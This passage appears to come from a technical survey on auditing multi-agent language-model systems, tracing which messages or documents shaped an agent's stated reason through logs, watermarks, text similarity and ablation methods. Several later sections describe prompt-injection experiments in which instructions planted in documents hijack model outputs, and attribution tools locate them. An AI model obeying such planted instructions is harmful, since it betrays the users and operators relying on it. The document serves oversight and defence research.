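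A common way to make changes to a log detectable is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one and give the latest hash to an outside party. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident audit trails for agents, anchored to a blockchain. However, a verifier may need to see material that the company has to keep confidential. Wang and colleagues suggest that committing to the graph's nodes, links and order might be enough to expose deletions without revealing any contents. No such scheme ensures that the links are correct or stops a harness from logging something false.

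### When the logs are gone

Text often outlives its log, for instance when a company forwards a report that several agents wrote together. Implicit Execution Tracing (IET) prepares for this by hiding a signature in the text itself. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. An auditor with a registry of the keys can later work out who wrote which part:

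1. Slide a window of 64 tokens along the text, 16 tokens at a time.
2. Score each window against every key. The writer's own key gives scores that are positive on average, while the other keys average about zero.
3. Smooth the scores and assign each stretch of text to the agent whose key scores highest.
4. Place a boundary wherever the leading agent changes, and read off the order in which the agents wrote.

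In tests with groups of four to six agents, all running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, IET identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of tokens. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, identified it for at most 32%. Two older watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%. IET was only modestly better than these schemes on this measure, but much better at recovering how the text passed from agent to agent. The signature caused no detectable loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, although 100 problems of each type are too few to reveal a small loss.

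Light editing does little damage to the IET signal. Cutting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by 0.6%, translating it into French and back by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unsigned text by 5.6%. These tests gave the detector the true boundaries between agents, which made detection easier, and the translations kept much of the original wording. Heavier paraphrase weakens the signal further, and the tests did not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. IET also works only if every agent's operator installed it before the text was written.

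Even a perfect result would identify only who produced the words. If the analyst restates P's claim about the doubling in its own words, the sentence carries the analyst's signature. A long verbatim quotation from P might still score highest on P's key, because the score depends on the tokens, but "A's outages doubled" is far too short to fill a 64-token window. The auditor would learn that the analyst wrote the paragraph, but not whether its claim came from R, P or training.

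## Matching the wording and meaning of a reason to its sources

If the log shows that the analyst read both R and P's message before it wrote its sentence, an auditor can compare the texts. Unlike a signature hidden in the text, this needs no preparation by whoever runs the agents. Resemblance is evidence of influence only if the texts are more alike than they would have been had the analyst not read R or P's message, because language models often write similar things without reading each other.

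### Shared words

Lexical measures compare exact wording. Many of them cut each text into *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Let G(y) be the set of n-grams in a reason *y*, and G(s) the set in a source *s*. Plagiarism detectors such as the one in *Design a Persian Automated Plagiarism Detector (AMZPPD)* (2014) use two ratios of this kind:

containment = |G(y) ∩ G(s)| / |G(y)|

Jaccard similarity = |G(y) ∩ G(s)| / |G(y) ∪ G(s)|

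Containment and Jaccard both start from the number of n-grams that the reason and the source share. Containment divides this by the number of n-grams in the reason, and Jaccard divides it by the number in the two texts together, so a long source lowers the Jaccard score even if it contains the whole reason.

Two other measures take word order into account more directly. The longest shared span is the longest run of words that appears in both texts. *Plagiarism* (2018) defines the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, as the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

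Suppose R's table has a row that reads "Supplier A outages Q2 4 Q3 8". The analyst wrote "its outages doubled last quarter", and P wrote "A's outages doubled". With single words as the n-grams, and edits counted in words, the scores are:

| Measure | Analyst and P's message | Analyst and R |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Jaccard similarity | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Longest shared span | 2 words | 1 word |
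| Edit distance | 3 | 6 |

All four favor P's message, but only because R is a table. If R had contained the sentence "Supplier A had four outages two quarters ago and eight last quarter", it would share three words with the reason ("outages", "last" and "quarter"). Its containment would rise to 0.60, above P's, but its Jaccard score would be 0.21, still below P's, so the two measures would point to different sources for the reason.

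Longer matches are harder to explain by chance. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version of containment that counts a word only if it belongs to a matching run of some minimum length. To check whether training tasks overlapped with test tasks, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) looked for shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens. It also searched mathematical expressions for shared runs of eight tokens, but treated these only as leads because such short runs may be common formulas. The analyst's reason has five words, so it can't contain a 13-word match, and many other stated reasons are also too short to meet the thresholds that make it safe to infer copying.

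### Shared meaning

None of these measures would connect "its outages doubled" with "service failures went up twofold". An *embedding* can. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

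Embeddings find some links that word counts miss. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) examined about 50,000 comments on Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents. They found that 56% of the comments shared no content words with the post above them. Of these, 29% were still clearly closer in meaning to their own post than to random posts.

But a text and its denial are about the same thing, so their embeddings can be close. If a second peer had written "A's outages did not double", an embedding might well match the analyst's sentence to that message. Usman and Williamson (2026) ran into both problems when they tried to track a false claim through groups of agents in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. A keyword search found no matches, even though some posts restated the claim closely. Embeddings found the restatements but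 mixed up posts that endorsed the claim with posts that rebutted it.

### LMLineage

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a system around embeddings. It runs beside an agent and assigns each sentence of the agent's output to a source:

1. Compare every word of the sentence with every word of each input document, using embeddings of single words.
2. In each document, find the window (a stretch of consecutive words) that best matches the sentence.
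3. Compute an embedding for the whole sentence and one for each window, and take their cosine similarity.
4. Assign the sentence to the document whose window is most similar.
5. Use that similarity as the confidence in the source, and assign the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

The search in step 2 scores a window *w* by

score(w) = (average, over the words of the sentence, of the best cosine with any word in w) × √(length of w)

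When the average is positive, this score can only rise as a window grows, so the search needs a separate limit on window length. Hou and colleagues assume a window is about as long as the sentence when they estimate how much computation the search needs.

If the analyst's sentence has a similarity of 0.8 with the best window in P's message and 0.6 with the best window in R, LMLineage would credit P's message with 80% and the model's knowledge with 20%. R would get nothing, although it is the only independent support for the claim. The 20% also doesn't measure how much of the claim came from training. The model's share would have been higher if the analyst had simply paraphrased P more loosely. A model that recalled "Berlin" from training would get almost no credit for it if a retrieved document happened to contain the same sentence.

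Hou and colleagues tested the system on ten questions in Chinese, each with real web pages and an answer from a Qwen model. With a language model's help, they labeled the main source of each of the answers' 71 sentences as the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. Edit distance was useless here because it gave a similarity score of about 0.05, while a published threshold for plagiarism is about 0.51. Paraphrasing partly explains the low score, but edit distance also penalizes differences in length. A 1,000-word page that contains a five-word reason verbatim scores 0.005.

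They also replaced up to 75% of the tokens in a text at random. Lexical similarity to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.26, while embedding similarity fell only to 0.95. A text with three quarters of its tokens replaced this way can't have kept much of its meaning, so the result could just as well count against embeddings, though Hou and colleagues treat it as evidence for them.

To measure accuracy, they had three other models answer the same ten questions and scored the 198 resulting sentences against the original labels. On average, LMLineage found the right type of source for 72.5% of sentences. A line-by-line method, which matches each output sentence to the closest single sentence in the input, did so for 49.7%.

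The line-by-line method does worse because long documents have more chances to match. A web page in this test had between 1,000 and 6,000 sentences, while the user's prompt had two or three. If an unrelated sentence has a one in a thousand chance of looking very similar to the output, a three-sentence prompt has a 0.3% chance of containing a false match, and a 3,000-sentence page has a 95% chance. LMLineage reduces this bias by using only the best window from each document, but it probably doesn't remove the bias, because the best window in a long page is still chosen from thousands.

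An accuracy of 72.5% on ten questions in one language is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. When Hou and colleagues joined the same cases into sessions of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was between 55% and 63%. The system also had to identify only the type of source, not choose between two documents that make the same claim, as the auditor must with R and P's message. The labels came from reading the texts, so a correct answer means that LMLineage's answer matched a reader's judgment about where the content could be found, but nobody checked whether the model would have written the sentence without that source.

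### Agreement without contact

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when they have never communicated with each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

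Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose the same option, two of them will agree at least 64% of the time even if they have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using the other models' errors on each question to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide, and counting only agreement beyond that. Some pairs of models still shared more errors than others. Pairs tended to share more errors when their answers to unrelated prompts compressed together well, which reflects patterns in how they write. This held after controlling for similarity in meaning and for accuracy, but the association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 between the models'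 distance on this measure and their shared errors.

Free text shows the same tendency. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each. Among the 25 models they discuss in detail, responses from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". An auditor who found that motto in two agents' messages would naturally suspect copying, even though these models were prompted separately.

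Whether 0.71 to 0.82 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but say this only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a claim about similarity needs a proper null distribution, meaning the range of scores expected if the supposed effect were absent. Random pairs answer different requests, so any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than random pairs are. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues'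 tests. That is still an excess, but a much smaller one than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes them for 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two different people, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters to check this, the gap between the same-model and human similarity scores hardly changed. They did not report the same check for pairs of different models.

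The critics are right that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, and Davey and colleagues' data suggest that models add some similarity of their own. Both make it harder to trace a reason. If these scores carry over to short reasons, the analyst's sentence about outages could score 0.7 against a message that rejects Supplier A over its prices, only because both explain why A is a bad choice. If the analyst and P run on the same model, they may produce nearly the same sentence from R alone.

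### A baseline without the source

The auditor therefore needs to know how closely the analyst's reason would have matched P's message if the analyst had never read it. The way to find out is to give other agents the same task without the source:

1. Copy the analyst's context and take out P's message, along with anything that quotes it.
2. Run the same model on this context many times and collect the reasons it gives for rejecting A.
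3. Score each of these reasons against P's message, with the same measure that the auditor used on the real one.
4. Count how many score at least as high as the real one.

If *m* of *N* baseline reasons score at least that high, then

p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

estimates how often so close a match would turn up without P. Suppose the auditor collects 99 baseline reasons. If 60 of them are as close to P's message as the real one, p is 0.61 and the match is no evidence that the analyst took anything from P. If only two are, p is 0.03 and the match needs some explanation. A p of 0.03 doesn't mean that there is a 97% chance that P was the source. And if the auditor tests 30 messages in this way, about one of them will reach 0.03 by chance, for the same reason that long documents attract false matches.

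R has to stay in the context because, without it, few baseline agents would mention outages, and everything the analyst could have read in R would be attributed to P.

Cheaper baselines leave more to chance. Shekkizhar and Earle had no way to rerun the agents on Moltbook, so they subtracted the average overlap with ten random posts:

specificity = J(comment, its post) − average of J(comment, random post)

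where J is the Jaccard similarity of the content words. This removes vocabulary that an agent uses everywhere, but not what comes from the topic. An agent that knew the topic and had never read the post could still score well. Comparing agents that are in contact with agents that are not has another weakness. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examined agents on the platform Chirper.ai, points out that neighbors in a network may be similar because they influenced each other or because they were alike to begin with.

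Usman and Williamson ran a controlled version with groups of 12 agents that wrote short posts about platform policy over six rounds. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts by their peers, ranked by likes. Reading peers' posts made the final posts more similar in wording, but only by 0.008 for four small models and 0.011 for three larger ones, on a cosine measure that gives rare words extra weight. The average effect was positive for every topic. This is good evidence that the posts influenced the groups' wording, but the effect is far too small to show which agent borrowed from which.

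The baseline agents should also do as much work as the real ones. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, let identical copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had only read a briefing. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing to themselves shifted by about 0.7 points more than the briefing-only copies, and the difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant. The questionnaire measured attitudes, but wording may well drift in the same way. If so, a baseline agent that answers at once is a poor match for an analyst that wrote notes for an hour. Debates between agents need a similar control for what an agent would have changed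 by reflecting alone.

### Rare details, shared errors and timing

A match on an unusual detail is stronger evidence of a source than a match on an obvious one. Most agents that read "4" and "8" could come up with "doubled". If P had written "A's outages doubled, mostly during backups", and R had nothing about backups, a mention of backups in the analyst's sentence would point much more strongly to P. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the detail is among models doing this task. The self-help motto would look unique to someone who searched for it in human writing, but two models produced it independently.

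Errors can be especially revealing. Researchers who merge conflicting databases have long used them to detect copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives the reason: accurate sources agree on true values anyway, but two independent sources will seldom make the same mistake. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) works through an example with two sources that are right only 20% of the time, 50 possible wrong values, and a copier that copies 80% of its entries. A single shared value that is almost certainly false has a score of

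ln(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.794 / 0.0131) ≈ 3.89

Here 0.794 is the chance that the copied source gives the value, and 0.0131 is the chance that both sources arrive at it independently. A score of 3.89 means the shared error is about 49 times as likely if one source may have copied from the other.

The example assumes that independent sources spread their errors evenly over the 50 wrong values, but language models don't. If two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm, the chance of arriving at the value independently rises from 0.0131 to 0.38, and the factor drops from 49 to about 1.9. This is an extreme case, because the Helm questions had only three wrong options and an agent that misreports a figure has many more ways to be wrong. Even so, an auditor should measure the rate of shared errors in baseline runs rather than rely on a formula made for databases.

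A shared error also doesn't always identify the route. *Data Fusion* (2015) treats two sources as copying if they derive the same data from a common source, directly or through others. If the "8" in R is a typo, P and the analyst will both say "doubled", and the error comes from R whether or not the analyst relied on P. An error that P introduced is more useful. Suppose P had misread the table and written "tripled", and the analyst, with R's figures in front of it, also wrote "tripled". The auditor could then check how often the analyst's model makes that mistake from R alone. If it almost never does, P's message is the likely source.

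Timing over a longer period can give clues that the log of a single run doesn't. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that use sources' update histories to infer which ones copy from others. If P corrects a figure every Monday and the analyst's notes make the same correction every Tuesday, the analyst may be copying P, or both may be copying R, with P reading it a day earlier. The survey notes that several sources can copy from the same one and that copying can pass through intermediaries. Either can produce this pattern.

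### When the texts do not match

A source with a low similarity score may still have influenced the agent. The wording may have changed too much for the measure to detect a match, as in the posts that Usman and Williamson's keyword search missed. A source can also change a decision without supplying the stated reason, as when the record of highly rated refunds led a customer-service agent to issue another refund.

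*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tried to measure such hidden changes. In networks of 18 to 42 agents, one or two agents argued for a position on a policy while the rest read and reacted. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents a seven-point question about the policy and computed its stance from the probabilities of the possible answers. With a single persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents moved towards its position and ended up on its side. The agents' messages often echoed the persuader's style of argument, but only 0.18% announced a reversal and 12.4% a softening. The persuader may not have caused every shift, because with only one persuader, the number of its posts an agent had seen did not reliably predict how far that agent moved. Still, an auditor searching the messages for changed opinions would have missed most of the movement.

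One source's influence can even raise another source's score. Suppose P had written only "Check A's reliability before you decide", and the analyst then opened R and wrote "Supplier A had eight outages in Q3". The sentence would match R closely and P's message hardly at all, although the analyst might never have looked at R without P. P could also have written "Ignore the prices, they are out of date". If the analyst then left out a complaint about A's prices because of that message, there would be no text to compare with it.

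## Removing a source and measuring the change

Ablation directly tests whether a source influenced the agent, so the auditor can find sources that look nothing like the stated reason, such as a message in which P wrote only "Check A's reliability before you decide". To run the test, the auditor needs the exact context the agent read and a working copy of its model.

### Scoring the same sentence again

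The simplest ablation changes one step of a run. To test P's message, the auditor would:

1. Take from the log everything the analyst had in its context when it wrote "because its outages doubled last quarter".
2. Give the model this context, followed by whatever the analyst had written before those words, and record the log-probability of the words.
3. Delete P's message and record the log-probability again.
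4. Subtract the second number from the first.

The model generates no new text here, so repeating the measurement gives the same result, apart from rounding. A negative difference means P's message made the sentence less likely. Long passages tend to have larger differences because each token adds to the total, so a drop of 5 is large for a short reason but may be small for a full page.

The alternative is to let the model answer again without the source. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It generates a new answer from part of the context and compares it with the original using BLEU, a score based on shared n-grams. Unlike rescoring, this shows what the analyst would have said instead, for example that A is too expensive. But someone has to decide whether two answers give the same reason, and BLEU would miss a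 paraphrase because it compares wording.

Rescoring can also miss a source because step 2 keeps the analyst's earlier output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the document that mentions the birth year may barely affect the second sentence, because the first still contains the year. Likewise, if the analyst had begun its reasoning with "R lists four outages, then eight", deleting R would leave both figures in that sentence. The auditor would have to score that sentence too, or rerun the whole system from the point where R came in.

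### What to put in the gap

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences and join the rest, and note that this can change what the remaining text means. One example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Similarly, if the analyst's context contains a later remark such as "that figure seems high", deleting P's message could make the remark refer to a different figure.

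A placeholder such as "[message removed]" avoids some of these shifts, but it also signals that something is missing, which may affect the model's output. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. They show that this is equivalent to deleting the tokens while keeping all the others in their original positions. This method requires access to the model's internals, and "he" would still end up referring to John.

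An auditor can also replace the source instead of removing it. Swapping P's message for one of the same length about office hours tests the effect of what P said, separately from the fact that P wrote at all. Changing the "8" in R to a "4" tests whether the analyst's sentence depended on that number. However, the altered table now contradicts P's message, so the result reflects both the loss of the original evidence and the addition of conflicting evidence. The same source can therefore get different scores depending on the replacement.

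### Leaving out one source at a time

The *leave-one-out* score of a source *s* is Qian and colleagues' drop, computed for a reason *r* written from a context *C*:

LOO(s) = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without s)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) points out that scoring every source this way takes one pass through the model for the full context and another for each source.

Suppose the auditor tries every combination of the two sources in the supplier case and gets these invented results, measured from the context that contains neither:

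| Sources left in the context | Gain in log-probability of the reason |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| P's message alone | 4.5 |
| R alone | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

The sentence is about 150 times as likely with both sources as with neither, yet the leave-one-out score is only 5 − 4 = 1 for P's message and 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 for R. These scores add up to only 1.5 of the 5. The other 3.5 comes from what the two sources have in common, which is still available when the auditor deletes either one. This is called *redundancy*. The score of 1 means that P's message makes the sentence 2.7 times as likely for an analyst that already has R. The message could still have a large effect on an analyst without R.

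Another copy makes this worse. Suppose a second peer, Q, forwards P's message word for word, adding nothing to the gain. P's message and Q's now both score 0, while R still scores 0.5. Leave-one-out would rank R first and make both peers look irrelevant, although P's message alone produces a gain of 4.5. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same collapse in groups of agents, where the clone of a removed agent still makes the same contribution.

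Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, compared leave-one-out with a faster method they had trained to predict leave-one-out scores. They tested both on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence. The two methods were about equally good at finding the marked evidence when removing a single passage could significantly change the model's prediction. Leave-one-out did worse than the faster method when the evidence appeared twice or when the model could answer without the passages. However, the marks show which passages support the answer, not which ones influenced the model, so some of leave-one-out's misses may correctly reflect that removing the passage made no difference.

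Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the sources' combined effect. In an example from the TracLLM paper, one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Deleting either text removes nearly all of the gain from having both, so each gets nearly full credit and the scores add up to almost twice that gain.

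### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the sources. Imagine adding them to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order. A source's Shapley value is the average gain at the moment it joins. If v(T) is the gain with the set of sources T in the context, and there are *n* sources in all, then

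φ(s) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with s) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain *s*, and |T| is the number of sources in T. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in T come before *s*.

With two sources there are two orders. P's message adds 4.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 2.75. R adds 4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 2.25. The two values add up to 5, which is the full gain. The values add up to the full gain for any number of sources.

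The formula gives each source what only it contributes (1 and 0.5) and splits the shared 3.5 evenly, which yields 2.75 for P and 2.25 for the other source. The even split is a convention about fairness, not a finding about the analyst, so 2.75 out of 5 does not mean that 55% of the reason came from P. No actual deletion in this case changes the log-probability by either amount.

The values also depend on what the auditor counts as a source. With Q's copy in the context, P's message, Q's message and R each have a Shapley value of 1.67. P's value has fallen although its message hasn't changed. The peers' combined share has risen from 2.75 to 3.33 because one of them repeated the other. If the auditor treats the two messages as one source, the values go back to 2.75 for the peers and 2.25 for R.

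An even split also seems wrong because the log shows that P read R first. If R had never existed, P would presumably not have written "doubled", and the analyst would have had neither source. The loss would be 5, compared with R's leave-one-out score of 0.5 and Shapley value of 2.25. Single-step ablation can't measure this loss because it removes R from the analyst's context but keeps the message P wrote after reading R.

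Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every possible set of sources, which means more than a million scores for 20 sources. Researchers usually sample random orders of the sources instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares leave-one-out scores with Shapley values for choosing which passages to keep in a context. It concludes that leave-one-out is reasonable when computing power is limited, but that Shapley values are better when accuracy matters.

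### ContextCite

Researchers had been deleting parts of a model's input to explain its output for years before Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to text that a language model writes from documents. They named the problem *context attribution*, and most later work builds on their definitions and tests. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Divide the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
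2. Choose a random half of them, on average, by tossing a coin for each. Record the choice as a list *v* of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
3. Compute the probability f(v) of the original statement given only the sentences kept, and convert it to g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. For an unlikely text, this is almost the same as the log-probability.
4. Repeat this *n* times, then find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

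Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − w · vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The weight wⱼ is the score of source *j*. The first sum measures how badly a linear model, which adds up the weights of the sentences kept, predicts the results of the deletions. The second sum is a penalty, known as LASSO, that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is useful because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and finding a few large weights takes far fewer deletions than estimating every weight without the penalty. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

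Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's log-probability fell. They also used the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which tests whether the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. It adds up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, then checks whether these sums rank the deletions in the same order as the statement's actual probabilities do. An LDS of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

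The ContextCite paper reports both tests on responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about single Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite did as well as or better than attention weights, gradients, embedding similarity and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out needs one pass per sentence, which meant an average of 166 passes for each Wikipedia article.

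Another test of ContextCite used documents with planted instructions meant to hijack the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 cases each. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was right about the cause.

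The scores can also help check whether a statement is true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sources for one of its own answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. The model told its right answers from its wrong ones better this way than with the entire context. An auditor could check a stated reason the same way, by finding the sources that influenced it and judging whether they support it.

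Redundancy is a problem for ContextCite too. Fitted to all four combinations in the supplier case, without the penalty, the linear model gives P's message a weight of 2.75 and R a weight of 2.25. These equal the Shapley values, as they always do with two sources, though with more sources the two can differ. The fit itself is poor:

| Sources left in the context | Actual gain | Linear model's prediction |
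|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.9 |
| R alone | 4 | 3.1 |
| P's message alone | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Both | 5 | 5.9 |

A model that only adds up weights can't represent the fact that the second source adds little once the first is there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the linear model's fit on deletions that weren't used to train it, for example with the LDS. Here the LDS would be a perfect 1, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, which is right. Comparing the predicted gains with the actual ones would reveal the problem.

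### Long contexts

An agent's context can hold hundreds of passages, so later work has concentrated on reducing the computation required. Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, approximates leave-one-out scores with three shortcuts. First, it reuses the model's stored computations for all the text before the deleted source, which avoids about half the work in theory and made scoring 1.6 times as fast in practice. Second, it scores whole paragraphs and then examines only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. Third, it can use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the large model's own scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a one-billion-parameter model.

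Combining the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast, and the results still matched the large model's leave-one-out scores better than earlier methods did. But AttriBoT is designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, including their errors when sources are redundant. The paragraph shortcut assumes that a group's score is roughly the sum of its members' scores. That was nearly true in Liu and colleagues' test, with a correlation of 0.97, but it fails for P's message and R, which score 5 together and 1 and 0.5 separately. A small model may also know less from training than the large one, and so depend on a document the large one didn't need.

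TracLLM handles redundancy better. To find the *K* most influential texts among, say, 200, it repeats three steps:

1. Divide the texts into at most 2*K* groups and score each group.
2. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half, and start again unless every group is down to a single text.

TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring the groups first by leave-one-out, then by Shapley values from random orders, and then by the probability of the output when a group is the only context. Each search returns *K* texts with scores, and a text's final score is the highest it received in any search. For the Shapley values, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a group's gains, because a text that is very influential in some orders may add nothing in others. These changes make influential texts easier to find, but the scores no longer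 add up to the total gain, so they can't be used as shares of the credit.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by inserting the same malicious instruction five times into documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words on average. Each method then had to pick five passages. Precision is the share of these picks that contained some of the inserted text, and the ranges cover three sets of documents:

| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
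|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Each passage as the only context | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out's weak result is expected, since removing one copy leaves four others. Its low scores are correct in the narrow sense that no single copy was necessary. With 20 random orders instead of 5, Shapley values matched TracLLM's precision but took four to seven times as long.

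Testing each passage as the only context did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output. That method fails when sources work only in combination. Wang and colleagues showed this by planting one text saying that Bob's favorite phrase is "No idea." and another telling the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Testing passages individually found 14% of the planted material, while TracLLM found 95%. Because this experiment used GPT-4o-mini, the scores came from comparing newly generated answers using BLEU.

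Wang and colleagues also checked their results by generating answers again without the five passages that TracLLM had picked. With three malicious instructions in a document, the attack succeeded in 77% to 96% of cases before the passages were removed and in at most 3% afterward. This is good evidence that those passages had jointly caused the output, though it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

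Liaw and colleagues have since shown that estimating every leave-one-out score doesn't have to take more model evaluations as the context gets longer. Their method fades sources out gradually instead of deleting them, and estimates the effect of each full deletion from how the log-probability responds to small changes. The guarantee assumes that this response is smooth enough. So far they have tried the method on one prompt with 12 passages and a one-billion-parameter model, and they note that deleting each passage in turn may be faster in that case.

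### What the model already knew

Training can also make a source redundant. In the Berlin example, deleting the document that names the capital would hardly change the probability of the answer, because the model already learned it in training. The document would score near zero, as would an unrelated one, so a low score can mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content.

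For *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller built WMDP-Cyber++, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection they used to fine-tune (further train) the models and three from a collection they held back. They applied four methods to Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and the method from *TokenShapley* (2025), which calculates Shapley values for single tokens. The models learned from the fine-tuning, since accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

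They measured the methods with four metrics:

- The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) tests whether the *k* top-scoring passages matter to the model before fine-tuning. It is √(Util × RmI). Util is the share of the passages' total benefit to accuracy that the top *k* provide by themselves, and RmI is the share that disappears when they are removed.
- *Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks. Identical rankings score 1.
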